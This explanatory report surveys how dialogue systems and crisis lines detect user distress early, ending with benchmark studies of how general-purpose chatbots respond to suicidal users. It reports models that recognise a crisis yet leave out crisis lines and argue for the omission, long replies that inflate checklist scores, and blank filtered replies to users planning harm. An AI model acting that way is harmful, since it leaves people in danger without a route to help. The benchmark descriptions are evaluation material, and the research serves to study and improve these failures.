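A model can't detect distress without evidence in the conversation. Five models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3.8 Flash, read the clinic transcripts, and all found the same three frustrated one-word answers. A stronger model reading "No." would still have only that word and whatever came before it. The assistant can get more evidence by asking a question, as 988 counsellors routinely do when they ask about suicide.

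## Which signals give early warning?

Better cues shorten the detection delay much more than looser thresholds do. A detector can use signs from the system (such as a failed database query), the interaction (such as a rephrased question), the user's tone, timing and message length, and earlier conversations. Any of these gives early warning only if it appears long enough before the harm to act on.

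The studies below are about failing service and hostile discussions, not suicide risk. A user can be in crisis while the assistant is working perfectly, so a lack of faults doesn't show that the user is safe.

### Predicting failed calls from their first exchanges

AT&T's How May I Help You was an automated telephone system that asked callers an open question and tried to carry out their request. *Learning to Predict Problematic Situations in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde and colleagues, 2000) used 4,774 customer calls to test whether software could predict early that a call would go wrong. A call counted as a problem if the caller hung up, a human agent monitoring it took over, or the system carried out the wrong task.

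About 36% of calls were problematic, so always predicting success would have been right 64% of the time. A program that learned if-then rules beat that accuracy by 7 percentage points after one exchange, 14 after two, and 23 with the whole call.

*Automatically Training a Problematic Dialogue Predictor for a Spoken Dialogue System* (Walker, Langkilde-Geary and colleagues, 2002) is a fuller study that shows how waiting improved the program's predictions. The table scales the study's results to 100 calls, 33 of which were problematic.

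| What the program had heard | Problem calls found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 10 | 8 |
| First two exchanges | 16 | 4 |

Waiting for a second exchange halved the false alarms and found more of the problems. But 23% of the calls had only two exchanges, so in those the warning came just as the call was ending.

The most useful signals came from the system itself. After two exchanges, a program that predicted whether a call would succeed was right 75.9% of the time using only the speech recogniser's data, such as how long the caller spoke. It was right 74.5% of the time using only the dialogue history, such as how often the system had repeated a question. Always predicting success would have been right 67.1% of the time. One rule flagged a call when the system classified a long request as a request to dial a number, a mistake it often made.

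The program was worst at finding calls in which the system completed the wrong task without detecting the error. After two exchanges, it flagged only 31.5% of these calls, compared with 64% of those that ended in a hang-up. In one such call, a customer wanted to know how much their bill was. The system treated this as a request to charge a call to another number, collected the digits and thanked the customer.

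When the researchers retrained the program on equal numbers of wrong-task and successful calls, it flagged 79% of the wrong-task calls, but also 39% of the successful ones.

### Checking each reply before the user sees it

Later research on dialogue breakdown detection evaluates single replies instead of whole calls. *ChatChecker* (2025) describes the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, a series of competitions in which people label each reply by whether the conversation is easy to continue, difficult to continue smoothly, or difficult to continue at all. For example, a chatbot has probably caused a breakdown if it says it's nice to go shopping alone and two replies later says it's fun to go with somebody.

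Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, trained a small language model to check an assistant's replies for breakdowns before the user sees them, which is about as early as a warning can come. If the small model flags a breakdown with enough confidence, a larger model rewrites the reply.

On the English challenge data, the small model classified 81.5% of replies correctly, up from 73.2% before training. The published scores imply that more than half of those replies were breakdowns, so the test is weak evidence of how often the model would raise false alarms in a service where most replies are fine.

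The researchers also tested the model on a held-out part of BETOLD, a collection of 13,524 real phone calls with automated agents. In about a third of the calls, the caller gave up late in the call by hanging up or asking for a person. The model classified 67.2% of the test calls correctly, about the same as always predicting success. The best of the larger models reached 77.7%. All of the models saw the whole call, so these results don't show whether they could give early warning. The calls were also hard to judge because the dataset replaces the callers' words with codes to protect their privacy.

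Modern assistants produce other signs of this kind, such as failed tool calls. When an assistant queries an order database and gets an error, the software registers the failure before the assistant writes a reply. One failure is weak evidence, because a second try may work, but an assistant that has failed three times to open an order probably can't help with it. Another sign is a request that drifts outside the assistant's scope, which one of Alibaba's two monitors looked for. None of the studies in this section measured how often either sign leads to a failed conversation, so a company would have to find out from its own logs.

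Low confidence is a useful signal only when the system detects that it may be wrong. In the refund chat, the assistant matched every message to a topic and gave a true statement about the wrong item, so its confidence could have been high throughout.

### Repeated questions and mismatched answers

When the system doesn't notice its own mistake, the user often does, and then asks again, corrects the assistant or requests a person. The Taobao classifier that Liu and colleagues built, called DAMI (Difficulty-Assisted Matching Inference), looks for the first of these reactions in particular. It handles each message in four steps:

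1. It converts the message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its words, their order and their grammatical roles. Rare words get more weight because they make a message harder to understand.
2. It adds a score for emotional tone from a standard sentiment tool.
3. It compares the vector with that of every earlier message by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. A high total suggests that someone is repeating themselves.
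4. A neural network that reads the messages in order estimates the probability that the chat should go to a person at this point.

Liu and colleagues trained and tested DAMI on 3,500 chats about clothing and 4,000 about makeup, with about ten messages each. Experts marked a message as "transferable" if the customer asked for a human agent, expressed negative emotion or got an unsatisfactory answer, and sometimes if either side repeated itself. They marked about 19% of messages this way.

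The next table shows F1 scores out of 100, where higher is better. The best earlier method scored about 62 on both sets of chats.

| Version of DAMI | Clothing | Makeup |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.2 | 69.3 |
| Without emotional tone | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Without difficulty of wording | 65.3 | 64.4 |
| Without comparison to earlier messages | 63.7 | 63.8 |

Comparing messages helped most and tone helped least. Part of this result comes from the labeling, since the experts could use repetition as a reason for the label. The ranking also depends on how alarms are scored. When Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for alarms close to the right message, removing tone lowered the score about as much as removing the comparison.

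In one test chat, a customer asked several times about a buy-two-get-one-free offer. DAMI raised its first alarm at message 7, when the chatbot sent a long and mostly irrelevant list of promotions. In message 9, the customer wrote that they didn't understand how to order. A competing model raised its first alarm at message 10, and the customer asked for a human in message 12. One example doesn't show how early the alarm typically comes, but it does show that a bad answer can be a warning sign before the customer complains.

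The datasets can't show how many needless handoffs DAMI would cause in ordinary traffic. At least 92% of the chats in each dataset contain a transferable message, so a program that transferred every customer at some point would rarely be wrong about whether a chat needed a handoff.

Repetition also causes predictable false alarms. Deng and colleagues found that a customer who keeps asking why a problem happened may already have the solution. In appointment booking, every kind of detector that Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested tended to mistake a string of "no" answers for frustration when the user was only turning down unsuitable times.

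### Tone and the cost of a handoff

A steady decline in a user's tone is more worrying than a single irritated message, which may pass. Zhong, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff*, added a running estimate of the user's state to a handoff model that also predicts customer satisfaction. The estimate is an average of the messages' tone, weighted toward later messages. In a ten-message chat, the last message has about 2.5 times the weight of the first.

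The estimate of the user's state then adjusts the handoff decision. Suppose the original model gives a message a 55% chance of being normal and a 45% chance of needing a transfer, and the user's state is estimated as 20% positive, 50% negative and 30% neutral. The method ignores the neutral part and multiplies normal by positive (0.55 × 0.20 = 0.11) and transfer by negative (0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225). Transfer now scores higher, so the decision changes from normal to transfer.

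This adjustment raised F1 from 63.5 to 67.6 on one new set of Taobao chats and lowered it from 67.1 to 66.6 on another. When the scoring gave partial credit for near misses, results on both sets improved by four to five points. As printed, the formula gives some weight to messages that the user hasn't sent yet. If the software worked that way, part of the gain came from information that no live system would have.

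The second addition was labour cost, a small training penalty for each handoff the model predicts, meant to discourage needless ones. With it, needless handoffs fell from 59.0% to 53.4% of DAMI's errors on the clothing chats, and F1 barely changed. This is only weak evidence of a saving, because the share also falls if the model misses more customers who need a person.

The "causal" in the title refers to a diagram of the researchers' assumptions about what affects what. For example, they assume that the dialogue affects the user's feelings, and that those feelings affect the need for a handoff. They didn't test these assumptions by changing anything in live chats.

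### Comparing detectors on real conversations

Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' 2024 study is the most direct comparison of methods for detecting frustration in a deployed system. The table lists the methods' macro-F1 scores.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.41 |
| Emotion classifiers | 0.40–0.60 |
| Sentiment tool | 0.34–0.65 |
| Breakdown detector | 0.71 |
| Language models reading the whole conversation | 0.83–0.87 |

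The paper's abstract reports a 16% relative gain for language models, but the increase from 0.71 to 0.87 is a gain of 16 points, or about 22% in relative terms.

The breakdown detector used ten simple measurements, including message length, the number of turns and the similarity of successive messages. None of them measured emotion, yet the detector did better than every tool designed to recognise feelings. The researchers had fitted it to the company's own conversations, which gave it an advantage over the ready-made emotion tools. It still found only 46% of the frustrated conversations.

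Even the language models did poorly in conversations of up to three turns, where they had little context. That is a problem for early warning, because the first few turns of a longer conversation give them just as little. The human labels were also uncertain, because the three experts who assigned them agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

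### Pauses, message length and earlier contacts

In the AT&T calls, the duration of the caller's speech was a better sign of trouble than the number of words. Walker and colleagues cite earlier research that people slow down when a system has misunderstood them. Slowing down makes the next misunderstanding more likely, because the designers trained the recogniser on speech at normal speed.

Text provides less information of this kind. Users in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' conversations averaged 3.1 tokens per turn, which leaves little room for messages to get shorter. A pause is ambiguous too, since the customer may be angry, looking for an order number or gone. Length and timing probably work best as supporting evidence for another sign, such as a rephrased question.

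A customer's earlier contacts are available before the first message of a new chat. If the customer wrote yesterday about the same refund, the assistant can start with a lower threshold for handing the chat to a person. But 43% of the chats in the Alibaba experiment led to another within a week, so handing over every returning customer would overwhelm the staff. A better rule would check whether the problem is the same and still unsolved. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues plan to follow users across calls, but their published detector treats each conversation separately.

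### Forecasting hostility

Research on online arguments comes closest to measuring how early a warning can arrive. In *Trouble on the Horizon*, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) introduced CRAFT, a model that forecasts whether a discussion will turn hostile and updates the forecast after every comment. They describe the main difficulty as an unknown horizon. A discussion can end or turn hostile at any time, so the model has no way to determine how long it can wait before giving a warning.

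Tran and colleagues compared CRAFT with 12 newer models on the same forum discussions. When the models correctly predicted a personal attack, they did so an average of 3.9 to 4.7 comments ahead. CRAFT had the longest lead but raised false alarms in 55.5% of the discussions that stayed civil. Gemma2, the most accurate model, had the shortest lead and raised false alarms in 34.2% of them. A model that raises alarms readily tends to raise them early, so lead times are hard to interpret without false-alarm rates.

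Training can also make warnings come earlier. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, trained a model on conversations as they developed instead of only on the last moment before the outcome. This gave earlier warnings with a slightly lower F1 when the data was good, but made the forecasts much worse when the data was poor.

Kim and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by testing whether tension might pass. When Gemma2 is about to raise an alarm, a language model writes ten possible next comments, and Gemma2 rescores the discussion with each one added. If at least eight of the ten bring the score back below the threshold, the system waits for the real next comment.

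Using simulation cut false alarms from 34.3% to 26.7% of civil discussions, and warnings still came almost four comments before an attack on average. But it also lowered the share of attacks caught from 76.1% to 68.4%. A stricter threshold without simulation, chosen with hindsight to give the same false-alarm rate, would still have caught 66.8%, so most of the improvement in false alarms didn't depend on simulation.

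Waiting looks more worthwhile when attacks are rare. In the test data, about half of the discussions ended in an attack. If only 50 in 1,000 did, waiting would prevent about 72 false alarms but lead to about 4 more missed attacks.

These lead times don't translate directly to service chats. Four comments can be a long time in a forum, but four messages are half of an eight-message chat. The models also predict insults, and many customers whose problems remain unsolved never write one.

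### Do system-side signs come before emotional ones?

Technical signs probably appear before emotional ones when the system makes a detectable mistake, such as a failed query or an irrelevant reply, because the mistake happens before the user can react to it. At Alibaba, technical alarms came earlier in a chat than emotional ones, but those were different chats with different problems. A study would have to record both kinds of sign in the same conversations to measure how far one precedes the other.

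When the system gives a wrong answer with high confidence, it may produce no sign of the error, and the first clue is then the user's correction or repeated question. This can still come well before the user gets angry. In the refund chat, the customer rephrased the question in turn 4 and became furious in turn 7.

A detector should therefore check the assistant's work first and watch for repetition when those checks find nothing. Tone is still useful as a later safeguard, and it matters more when the assistant isn't the cause of the distress.

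### Do the cues transfer to other users?

After two exchanges, the predictions of Walker and colleagues' program were right 80.3% of the time when it used only measurements that didn't depend on AT&T's particular services, and 79.2% of the time when it used the full set. This suggests that signs like long utterances and repeated prompts could also give early warning in other systems, although the researchers tested them only on AT&T's calls.

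A detector can be much less accurate in one language than in another. Ghassel and colleagues trained their small model on English and Japanese conversations, and it classified 81.5% of English replies correctly but only 67.9% of Japanese ones. They blame a shortage of Japanese training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that they gave only written instructions, scored 82.7% in English and 81.3% in Japanese. A gap between languages may therefore come from the detector rather than the cues.

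Performance can drop even within one language. Hernandez Caralt and colleagues tested an emotion classifier trained on staged customer conversations, and it reached a macro-F1 of only 0.60 on real ones. People in the staged conversations rarely repeated themselves and almost never asked for a human. Developers sometimes adapt a method to each setting. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025), which forecasts hostility among programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub, has a language model summarise how a discussion is developing before it predicts the outcome. The researchers changed the summary instructions to fit patterns they had found on GitHub.

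It is harder to assess how well these signals work across cultures and user groups. Kim and colleagues warn that their system may reflect the norms of the few English-language communities it learned from. A blunt "no, wrong" may be a sign of anger from one user but ordinary for another. Walker and colleagues added callers' age and gender, along with transcripts and other hand-labelled details, to a version of their predictor that already used information about whether the system had understood each request. Accuracy after two exchanges rose from 85.7% to 86.9%, a gain that could be due to chance.

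That result doesn't show that the detector worked equally well for everyone. The detector could miss more problems among older callers, for example, and still have the same overall accuracy. A company that serves people from different language or demographic groups should measure missed cases and false alarms separately for each group before using the same threshold for all of them.

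## How do crisis lines find the people who cannot wait?

Crisis lines find people in danger mainly by asking, because signs of a failing service are little help. Counsellors on 988, the US crisis line, must ask everyone about suicide. This rule applies at more than 200 independent centres, which answer the line's calls, texts and online chats.

### Why counsellors ask everyone

In 2003 and 2004, researchers followed up 801 callers whom staff at eight US crisis centres had classed as not suicidal. Nearly 12% said they had thought about suicide during the call or since, according to *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* (2007). Joiner and colleagues (2007), who proposed risk-assessment standards for the US network, report that 52 of these callers said they were already having suicidal thoughts when they called. Only 27 of the 52 said they had told the crisis worker, and the centres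 hadn't assessed the risk for any of them.

If workers had waited for callers to raise the subject, they would therefore have identified about half of this group, even though all of them had phoned a crisis line. The numbers are small and rely on callers' memories. They also show that hearing about suicidal thoughts isn't enough unless the worker then assesses the risk.

The *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask two questions, which they can put in their own words. One is whether the person has thought about suicide in the past few days, including today. Asking about several days lets people start with an earlier thought if they aren't ready to talk about the present. Counsellors must also ask whether the person has done anything today to harm themselves, because an attempt may already be in progress.

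Crisis line responders don't always follow screening rules. The Veterans Crisis Line, a separate service that callers can also reach through 988, has reviewers check conversations against 48 standards. In fiscal year 2025, responders fell short on screening for a suicidal plan or intent in 5% of reviews, according to *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026), by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

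### From the first question to the follow-up call

The 988 policy and 988 Lifeline's guide to it describe roughly this sequence:

1. **Connection and immediate safety.** The counsellor builds rapport and asks the two questions early on.
2. **Assessment.** If the person has had recent thoughts of suicide, the counsellor explores their desire to die, their intent to act, their capability of acting, and "buffers" such as ties to other people.
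3. **Safety plan.** Together they work out what the person will do if the thoughts return. The plan, ideally a written one, covers warning signs, ways of coping, distractions, people and professionals to contact, and how to make the person's surroundings safer.
4. **Warm transfer.** If the person needs someone to visit, the counsellor can arrange a mobile crisis team and pass on what they have learned. When a worried friend has made the call, the counsellor can set up a three-way conversation with the person at risk.
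5. **Emergency dispatch.** If someone at imminent risk can't or won't act to stay safe after the counsellor has tried less invasive options, or if an attempt is in progress, the counsellor must request emergency services with or without consent. The centre then has to check that help arrived, for example by staying on the line. A supervisor reviews every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours.
6. **Follow-up.** Since February 2023, centres have had to follow up with people who have current suicidal thoughts, according to Behavioral Health Link's *988's Vital Missing Piece*. No public state or federal dashboard reports how often they do.

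The second step considers how warning signs combine, not just how many there are. In its underlying model, the desire to die is fairly common and doesn't by itself mean imminent risk, but desire combined with both intent and capability does. When only one of those two accompanies desire, buffers may determine whether risk is imminent. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, knew of no study that had tested how much each factor contributes to imminent risk, so the model guides a counsellor's judgement but isn't a validated score.

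### How long people wait

The table shows the range of monthly figures for 988 from October 2024 to September 2025, as GAO reports them.

| Type of contact | Share answered | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 89–90% | About 30 seconds |
| Texts | 95–99% | About 1 to 9 minutes |
| Chats | 77–95% | About 1 to 5 minutes |

Part of the wait on 988 is deliberate, because the line tries a local centre first, where counsellors know the local services. If nobody answers, it moves people to a national backup centre, generally after two minutes for calls and five minutes for texts and chats, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026). Officials chose these limits to balance speed against local knowledge.

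The averages include only people who got an answer. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) lists call figures for each state and territory, which total 499,810 calls. Local centres answered 86.0% of them, 4.6% went to the national backup, and 9.4% ended before anyone answered. In Texas, 19% ended before anyone answered. Some callers change their minds or lose the connection, but the data can't show how many of the others were in danger.

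Abandonment rates also depend on how a state counts calls. Georgia requires its crisis line to keep the rate at 3% or less, but the rate had reached 18%, according to Healthbeat's *When suicidal calls come in, who answers?* (2026). The state then stopped counting callers who hung up within 30 seconds and calls that went to backup centres, which lowered the rate. Excluding very short calls is defensible because some are misdials, but the new rate isn't comparable with the old one.

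Shorter waits are possible with enough staff. The Veterans Crisis Line, which had 1,149 responders in April 2026, answered 99% of its calls within 20 seconds in fiscal year 2025. By contrast, about three in four 988 centres reported staff shortages in a 2025 survey cited in KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

### Putting the most urgent first

Crisis Text Line, a US service in which volunteer counsellors answer text messages, orders its queue by predicted risk. People write their first messages before a counsellor is free, so software can scan the messages and move the people who seem to be in most danger to the front.

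Crisis Text Line began in 2013 with a list of 50 words. Anyone who used one in an opening message went to the front of the queue, including people who wrote that they were not suicidal. The service's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* describes the model that replaced the list. The model scores words and phrases by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a phrase appears in high-risk conversations with how often it appears in all conversations. A phrase found in 10% of high-risk conversations but only 1% of all conversations is ten times as common in the high-risk group, which is strong evidence of risk.

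On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model produced 52% fewer false alarms than the word list and missed 13% fewer people at imminent risk. Its accuracy was 90.2%, but that figure means little unless we know how many texters were at risk.

A later version, built from neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. The service said it could now reach 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes. Both figures are self-reported and date from around 2018, and the service didn't give a false-alarm rate.

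The training method avoids one cause of late detection. Counsellors label each conversation in a survey after it ends, but the model learns only from the opening messages, so it learns which openings tend to come before a danger that the counsellor discovered later. If the counsellor never discovered the danger, the label is wrong.

An invented example shows how such a queue helps and whom its mistakes harm. Suppose 60 people are waiting, five of them in immediate danger, and a counsellor becomes free every 20 seconds.

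| How counsellors take people from the queue | Average wait |
|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 10.2 minutes |
| By risk: the 10 people the software flags (4 in danger, 6 not) | 1.8 minutes |
| By risk: the other 50 people (1 in danger, 49 not) | 11.8 minutes |

The average wait for the five people in danger falls from 10.2 to 3.8 minutes, but the one the software misses can expect to wait longer than before. Anyone flagged later will also go ahead of that person. A false alarm delays other people only briefly.

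The order of replies matters most when the queue is long. In the two days after the US election of November 2016, texts quadrupled, but high-risk texters got a reply in 39 seconds on average, according to an interview in Caring Magazine.

### When sending help does harm

Crisis lines have sometimes done too little. Gould and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Mishara and colleagues, who listened to 33 calls in which a suicide attempt was in progress. Counsellors were known to have sent emergency services in six, and in eight the caller decided to stop the attempt. In the other 19, the researchers observed nothing that reduced the danger. The network later adopted a policy on imminent risk to address such failures.

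Gould and colleagues then studied 491 calls from 2012 that counsellors at eight centres judged to involve imminent risk. In 39.1% of them, the counsellor reported that the risk had fallen far enough to make a rescue unnecessary. Callers agreed to emergency services in 19.1%, and counsellors sent them without the caller's cooperation in 24.6%. These are counsellors' own reports, and nobody checked what happened to the callers afterwards. The *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the 988 network, notes that contact with emergency services is much rarer across all calls to the 988 line, though rates vary between studies.

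A dispatch without the caller's consent can bring police to their door and put them in hospital against their will. It may traumatise people and discourage them from asking for help again, so the network treats it as a last resort. In its 2022 statement on police involvement, Vibrant acknowledges the "questionable efficacy" of a police response in preventing suicide. Vibrant still defends intervention, partly because research suggests that people at risk usually remain ambivalent about dying.

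Critics think the safeguards are too weak. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that the network's practices compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy. After the network revised its policy in December 2022, Jess Stohlmann-Rainey, a former crisis-line director, told Mad in America that the new policy was "not that different" from the old one in practice.

Call records can't show how many people avoid 988 for this reason, because those people never call. The fear can also make the screening questions less useful, since a caller who thinks a truthful "yes" will bring the police has a reason to say "no".

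An unnecessary question takes only a few seconds, but sending emergency services to someone who was safe can frighten them and make them harder to reach next time.

### Do callers get better?

Most studies suggest that people feel better by the end of a call. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers during their calls to eight US centres and followed up with 380 of them within three weeks. Suicidality fell during the call, and hopelessness and psychological pain kept falling afterwards. Intent to die did not fall any further, and 43.2% of those followed up had suicidal thoughts again. A caller's intent to die at the end of the call was the best predictor of later suicidality, which is a good reason to reassess it before hanging up.

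Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers to 12 centres, on average 13 days after the call:

- 97.7% said the call had helped, most of them "a lot".
- 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves, including 18.5% who said it had done so only "a little".
- 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since.

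The sample probably favours good results. Counsellors invited callers to take part at the end of the call, so anyone who had hung up in anger was missing. Counsellors also didn't approach callers who needed emergency services. The 97.7% figure isn't evidence against the critics of involuntary dispatch, because the study excluded the people most likely to have experienced it.

More seriously, neither study had a control group. People tend to call when they feel worst, and many would feel somewhat better an hour later even if nobody had answered. Without similar people who didn't get through, researchers can't separate this natural recovery from the effect of the call. Callers' belief that the call saved them is important evidence, but callers can't know what they would have done without it.

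The same limit applies to follow-up calls. *Follow-up with callers to the national suicide prevention lifeline* (Gould, Lake and colleagues, 2018) used data on 550 callers from six centres. About 80% of those interviewed said the follow-up had stopped them from killing themselves, and 90.6% said it had kept them safe, but the study did not compare them with similar callers who received no follow-up.

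The studies also can't show which part of a call helps. In the 2025 interviews, callers who felt that the counsellor had listened and worked with them reported better results on all three outcomes, including fewer returning suicidal thoughts. Good listening may have helped, or callers who were already recovering may have remembered the counsellor more kindly. A referral to mental-health services made no detectable difference, perhaps partly because many people don't act on one. Gould, Munfakh and colleagues interviewed 654 callers for *National suicide prevention lifeline* (2012) and found that only about half of those with a mental-health referral used such care afterwards.

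Leaving suicidal callers unanswered for an experiment would be unethical. Researchers can randomly assign different kinds of help instead, but they have rarely done so. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials, only one of which measured longer-term effects.

The best evidence of an effect on deaths comes from comparing populations. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) reports that from July 2022, when 988 launched, to December 2024, suicide deaths among Americans aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the earlier trend, or 4,372 fewer than expected. The gap was larger in the ten states where use of the line grew most. According to Fortune (2026), it was smaller among people over 65, who are less likely to call, and there was no similar change in England.

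These comparisons make coincidence less likely, but they don't establish that 988 was the only cause, because states also expanded mobile crisis teams and other services in the same years. The result doesn't show whether quick answers, the screening questions or something else about the service made the difference.

### Where the comparison with assistants fails

Crisis lines ask about suicidal thoughts at the start, while most automated systems wait for a sign of them. Waiting can miss people like the callers who kept their suicidal thoughts to themselves. An assistant could ask too, but its situation differs from a crisis line's in two ways.

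People who contact a crisis line have chosen to seek help and can expect a question about suicide, unlike someone arguing about a refund. If an assistant asked every customer, very few would truthfully answer "yes", because crises are rare in ordinary chats. Some people would find the question alarming or intrusive, and they might not trust the company with the answer. An assistant therefore needs some reason to ask, even a weak one.

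The other difference is that the person who asks on a crisis line is trained to deal with the answer. When a caller says "yes", the counsellor can start assessing the risk at once. If an assistant asks the same question and gets the same answer, it has ended only the detection delay, and the user is still waiting for a person.

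## Do general-purpose assistants recognise a crisis and act on it?

When someone tells a general-purpose assistant about suicidal thoughts, the assistant has to recognise the danger and then act on it, for example by asking how immediate it is or giving a crisis line number. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. Detailed results from DistressBench, which Scale AI released in October 2026, support a narrower version of that claim.

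### How DistressBench scores a reply

Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of DistressBench's 718 conversations. The user sends one message in 299 of them and three in nearly all the others. The messages stay the same whatever the assistant replies. The user states the distress openly in 77% of the conversations and only hints at it in the rest.

Each conversation has its own checklist of about ten criteria. In most cases, a language model drafted the criteria and a clinician rewrote them. The clinician gave every criterion a weight from 1 to 20. Three language models judge whether the assistant's final reply meets each criterion, and the majority verdict counts. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

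Suppose a checklist has three criteria: recognising suicidal thoughts (weight 10), giving the 988 number (18), and suggesting a way to get through the next hour (12). A reply that meets the other two criteria but doesn't mention 988 scores (10 + 12) / 40 = 55%.

Rein and colleagues ran each of 25 models three times on every conversation. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 came first with 88.4%, the median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, also from Meta, came last with 41.2%. The clinicians' own example answers scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the checklist in front of them.

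| What the criteria ask for | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognising the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Pointing to suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalation (practical steps to reduce the distress) | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Saying that the assistant is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

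The models did best where they only had to avoid doing something wrong. The last row matters less than it seems to, because the drafting software added a criterion of this kind to every checklist, whether or not a clinician would have. The de-escalation figure is more worrying, because a reply can be kind and harmless and still contain nothing that helps the user get through the night.

The scores also hardly changed with urgency. They averaged 70.5% when the user was thinking about harm and 71.9% when the user was already acting on it, which is when a crisis counsellor's response changes most.

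Long replies have an advantage because they have more chances to meet a criterion. Muse Spark 1.2 wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 across all the models, and a statistical adjustment for length moves it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may go too far, because naming a crisis line also takes words, but someone in acute distress may not read a 747-word reply.

### What the 35.3% figure means

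Models met every criterion for recognising the crisis in 36,337 of the graded conversations. In 12,824 of these (35.3%), the model missed at least one criterion for pointing to resources. This failure rate was 15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2 and 69.6% for Llama 4 Maverick.

A conversation counts as a failure if the checklist asks for a particular service and the reply names a different one, so the result doesn't mean that a third of the simulated users got no help. Rein and colleagues therefore examined what the models had offered in a random sample of 200 of these failures.

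| What the model offered in the 200 failures | Share |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, anywhere in the conversation | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, anywhere in the conversation | 77.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route that fitted the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

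If the sample is typical, models offered no way to reach a person in about 2% of the conversations in which they fully recognised the crisis (5.5% of 35.3%), and no suitable way in about 3%. In most of the other failures, the advice was incomplete or generic, such as "talk to a professional" when the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step.

Some of the failures also depend on the scoring rule. In 25 of the 120 sampled multi-turn conversations, the model offered a route to help earlier but left it out of the final reply. A user could scroll up to find it, though people in crisis shouldn't have to.

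A language model first coded the conversations, and one of the researchers then recoded 20 of them without seeing its answers. The two agreed in 19 of the 20 on whether the assistant had offered any route to human help.

### Could the models have done better?

A model may leave out a crisis line because it can't tell that one is needed, or because its training favours a different kind of reply. To distinguish these causes, Rein and colleagues paired replies that had failed a criterion with replies that met it. They showed each pair to the model that had written the failed reply and asked which message was better. They also gave the model the criterion and asked which reply met it.

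The models could usually identify the reply that met the criterion, but they didn't rate it as the better message. This pattern accounted for 85% of the checklist weight in the test, while failure to tell the two replies apart accounted for 4%. When the missing item was a resource, 39.4% of the models' written explanations gave reasons for leaving it out.

To correct these omissions, the company would have to train the model to a different standard or build the referral into the product as a fixed step, because a more sensitive detector would do little about them.

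The result is weaker evidence about why a model left something out. Part of the preference was for style, since the models chose the alternative 34% of the time when another model had written it and only 10% when the clinician had. Choosing a good reply is also easier than writing one. Even after a model had chosen the better reply and identified what its own lacked, its second attempt met the missing criterion only 53% of the time.

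A safeguard can also block a reply entirely. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the researchers reached through a developer interface, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The evidence points to a content filter, though the researchers couldn't tell who operated it, and the consumer app may behave differently. Replies were blank in 34.2% of attempts in a category of escalating distress but only 0.8% in the category for suicide planning. Across all categories, however, they were blank in 17.8% of attempts when the user was planning harm and 2.4% when the user was only thinking about it. For the newer Claude Fable 5.1, the overall rate was 1.7%.

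### A second benchmark finds a similar gap

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play the user, so the conversation can adapt to what the assistant writes. Clinicians helped design 100 simulated users: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at no risk. Each has two conversations of up to 30 turns with the assistant. The simulated users can leave when they no longer expect useful answers, and many did so in apparent frustration.

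A second language model then grades the whole conversation on five points:

- whether the assistant detects a possible risk
- whether it asks clear questions to confirm the risk
- whether it guides the user to human care
- whether it is supportive
- whether it is open about the limits of AI

The grader answers up to 35 questions, mostly yes or no, starting with the most serious failures. The first failure it finds under a heading determines that heading's rating. Bentley, Belli and colleagues tested the scoring rules with clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, and the clinicians' ratings agreed well (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement).

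In a Harvard Business School working paper, Bentley, Van Ark and colleagues (2026) then used VERA-MH to test how safely ten general-purpose models handle suicide risk. The models did best at detecting risk, but none scored above 30 out of 100 on guiding the user to human care. Rein and colleagues consider this result the strongest evidence that the gap they found comes from the models and not from their benchmark.

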